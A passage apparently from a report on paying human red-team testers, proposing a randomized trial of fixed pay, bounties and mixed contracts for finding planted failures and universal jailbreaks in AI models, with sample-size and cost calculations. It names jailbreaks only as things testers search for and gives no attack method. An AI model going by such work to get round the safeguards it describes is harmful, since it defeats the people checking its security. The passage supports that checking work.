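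The "contradicted" verdict applies to the claim that generosity works by itself. The results from students in Munich had already given that claim fairly weak support, which makes the field results less surprising. Nobody in these studies tested an AI system, and none of the jobs lasted for weeks.

### A trial of fixed pay, bounties and mixtures

A developer could compare the contracts directly by assigning testers to them at random. Suppose it recruits 189 vetted testers and lets each spend up to 100 hours over ten weeks on a separate copy of a model. It plants failures that each tester finds at an average rate of 0.02 per hour of searching, and it replaces each failure after the tester finds it. A tester who searches for all 100 hours will find two on average.

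The developer can attach a large prize to one plant in 20, chosen at random, and tell testers only at the end whether they have won. If the bounty instead paid $3,000 for every plant, testers would have a fairly steady income, and the developer would learn little from the trial about how they respond to unlikely prizes.

| Contract | Fixed pay for 100 hours | Prize on one plant in 20 | Average pay for 100 hours of real search |
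|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pay | $6,000 | None | $6,000 |
| Bounty | None | $60,000 | $6,000 |
| Mixture | $3,000 | $30,000 | $6,000 |

An honest tester on the bounty contract has about a 90% chance of earning nothing, but the developer can still count every planted failure the tester finds. It should count finds from the logs, because testers on fixed pay have less reason to report what they find. The two contracts cost the same only if everyone searches. If testers idle, the bounty costs less, so the developer should compare cost per find as well as the number of finds.

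Suppose one contract leads testers to do only half as much real searching as another. They will find an average of one plant instead of two. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the trial needs approximately:

*testers per group = 7.85 × (sum of the two variances) ÷ (difference between the two averages)²*

If all testers were equally skilled, the variances would be two and one, and 24 testers per group would be enough. But skill varies a lot. If the standard deviation of testers' find rates equals the average, the variances rise to six and two, and each group needs 63 testers. Paying three groups of that size would cost about $1.1 million, plus the cost of making the plants.

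Real failures are far too rare for this purpose. In the running example, a tester has a 1.9% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in 100 hours of searching and just under a 1% chance in 50 hours. For these rates, the same formula gives about 2,580 testers per group.

| Outcome | Result of 100 hours | Result of 50 hours | Testers per group | Pay for three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted failures | 2 finds | 1 find | 63 | $1.1 million |
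| A real jailbreak that certainly exists | 9.5% chance of a find | 4.9% chance of a find | 483 | $8.7 million |
| A real jailbreak that has a 20% chance of existing | 1.9% chance of a find | 0.98% chance of a find | 2,580 | $46 million |

The last row also assumes that each tester works on a different, unrelated safeguard, so the trial would need more than 7,700 safeguards. If everyone tested the same one, there would be an 80% chance that it had no jailbreak. If it had none, all three groups would find nothing, however hard they searched, and the developer would learn nothing about the contracts.

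With 63 testers per group, the planted version could detect a 50% drop in searching but would probably miss a 20% drop, which would take about 500 testers per group to detect. A qualifying test could reduce the number of testers needed by measuring some of the differences in skill beforehand. Testers would also have to work under their contract for the full ten weeks, because in a one-day trial a burst of gratitude might look like a lasting effect. The results should include testers who quit. Otherwise, a bounty that drove away most of its testers could look good because only the keenest remained.

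Random assignment shows how a contract affects a given group of testers, but not which testers would choose it. To measure the two separately, as Herbst did with typists, the developer could ask all applicants which contract they prefer before assigning one at random. It could then see whether people who prefer bounties are better testers, and whether they lose more than others when they have to work for a fixed fee.

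Frequent plants would also reassure testers that there is something to find, a reassurance they lack when searching for a real jailbreak. To study discouragement, the developer could leave a random half of the copies without plants for the first 40 hours and then add them. Testers who kept searching would find the later plants at the normal rate, while those who had given up would miss them. If the bounty group missed many more than the fixed-pay group, a long search without success would discourage testers more under a bounty than under fixed pay.
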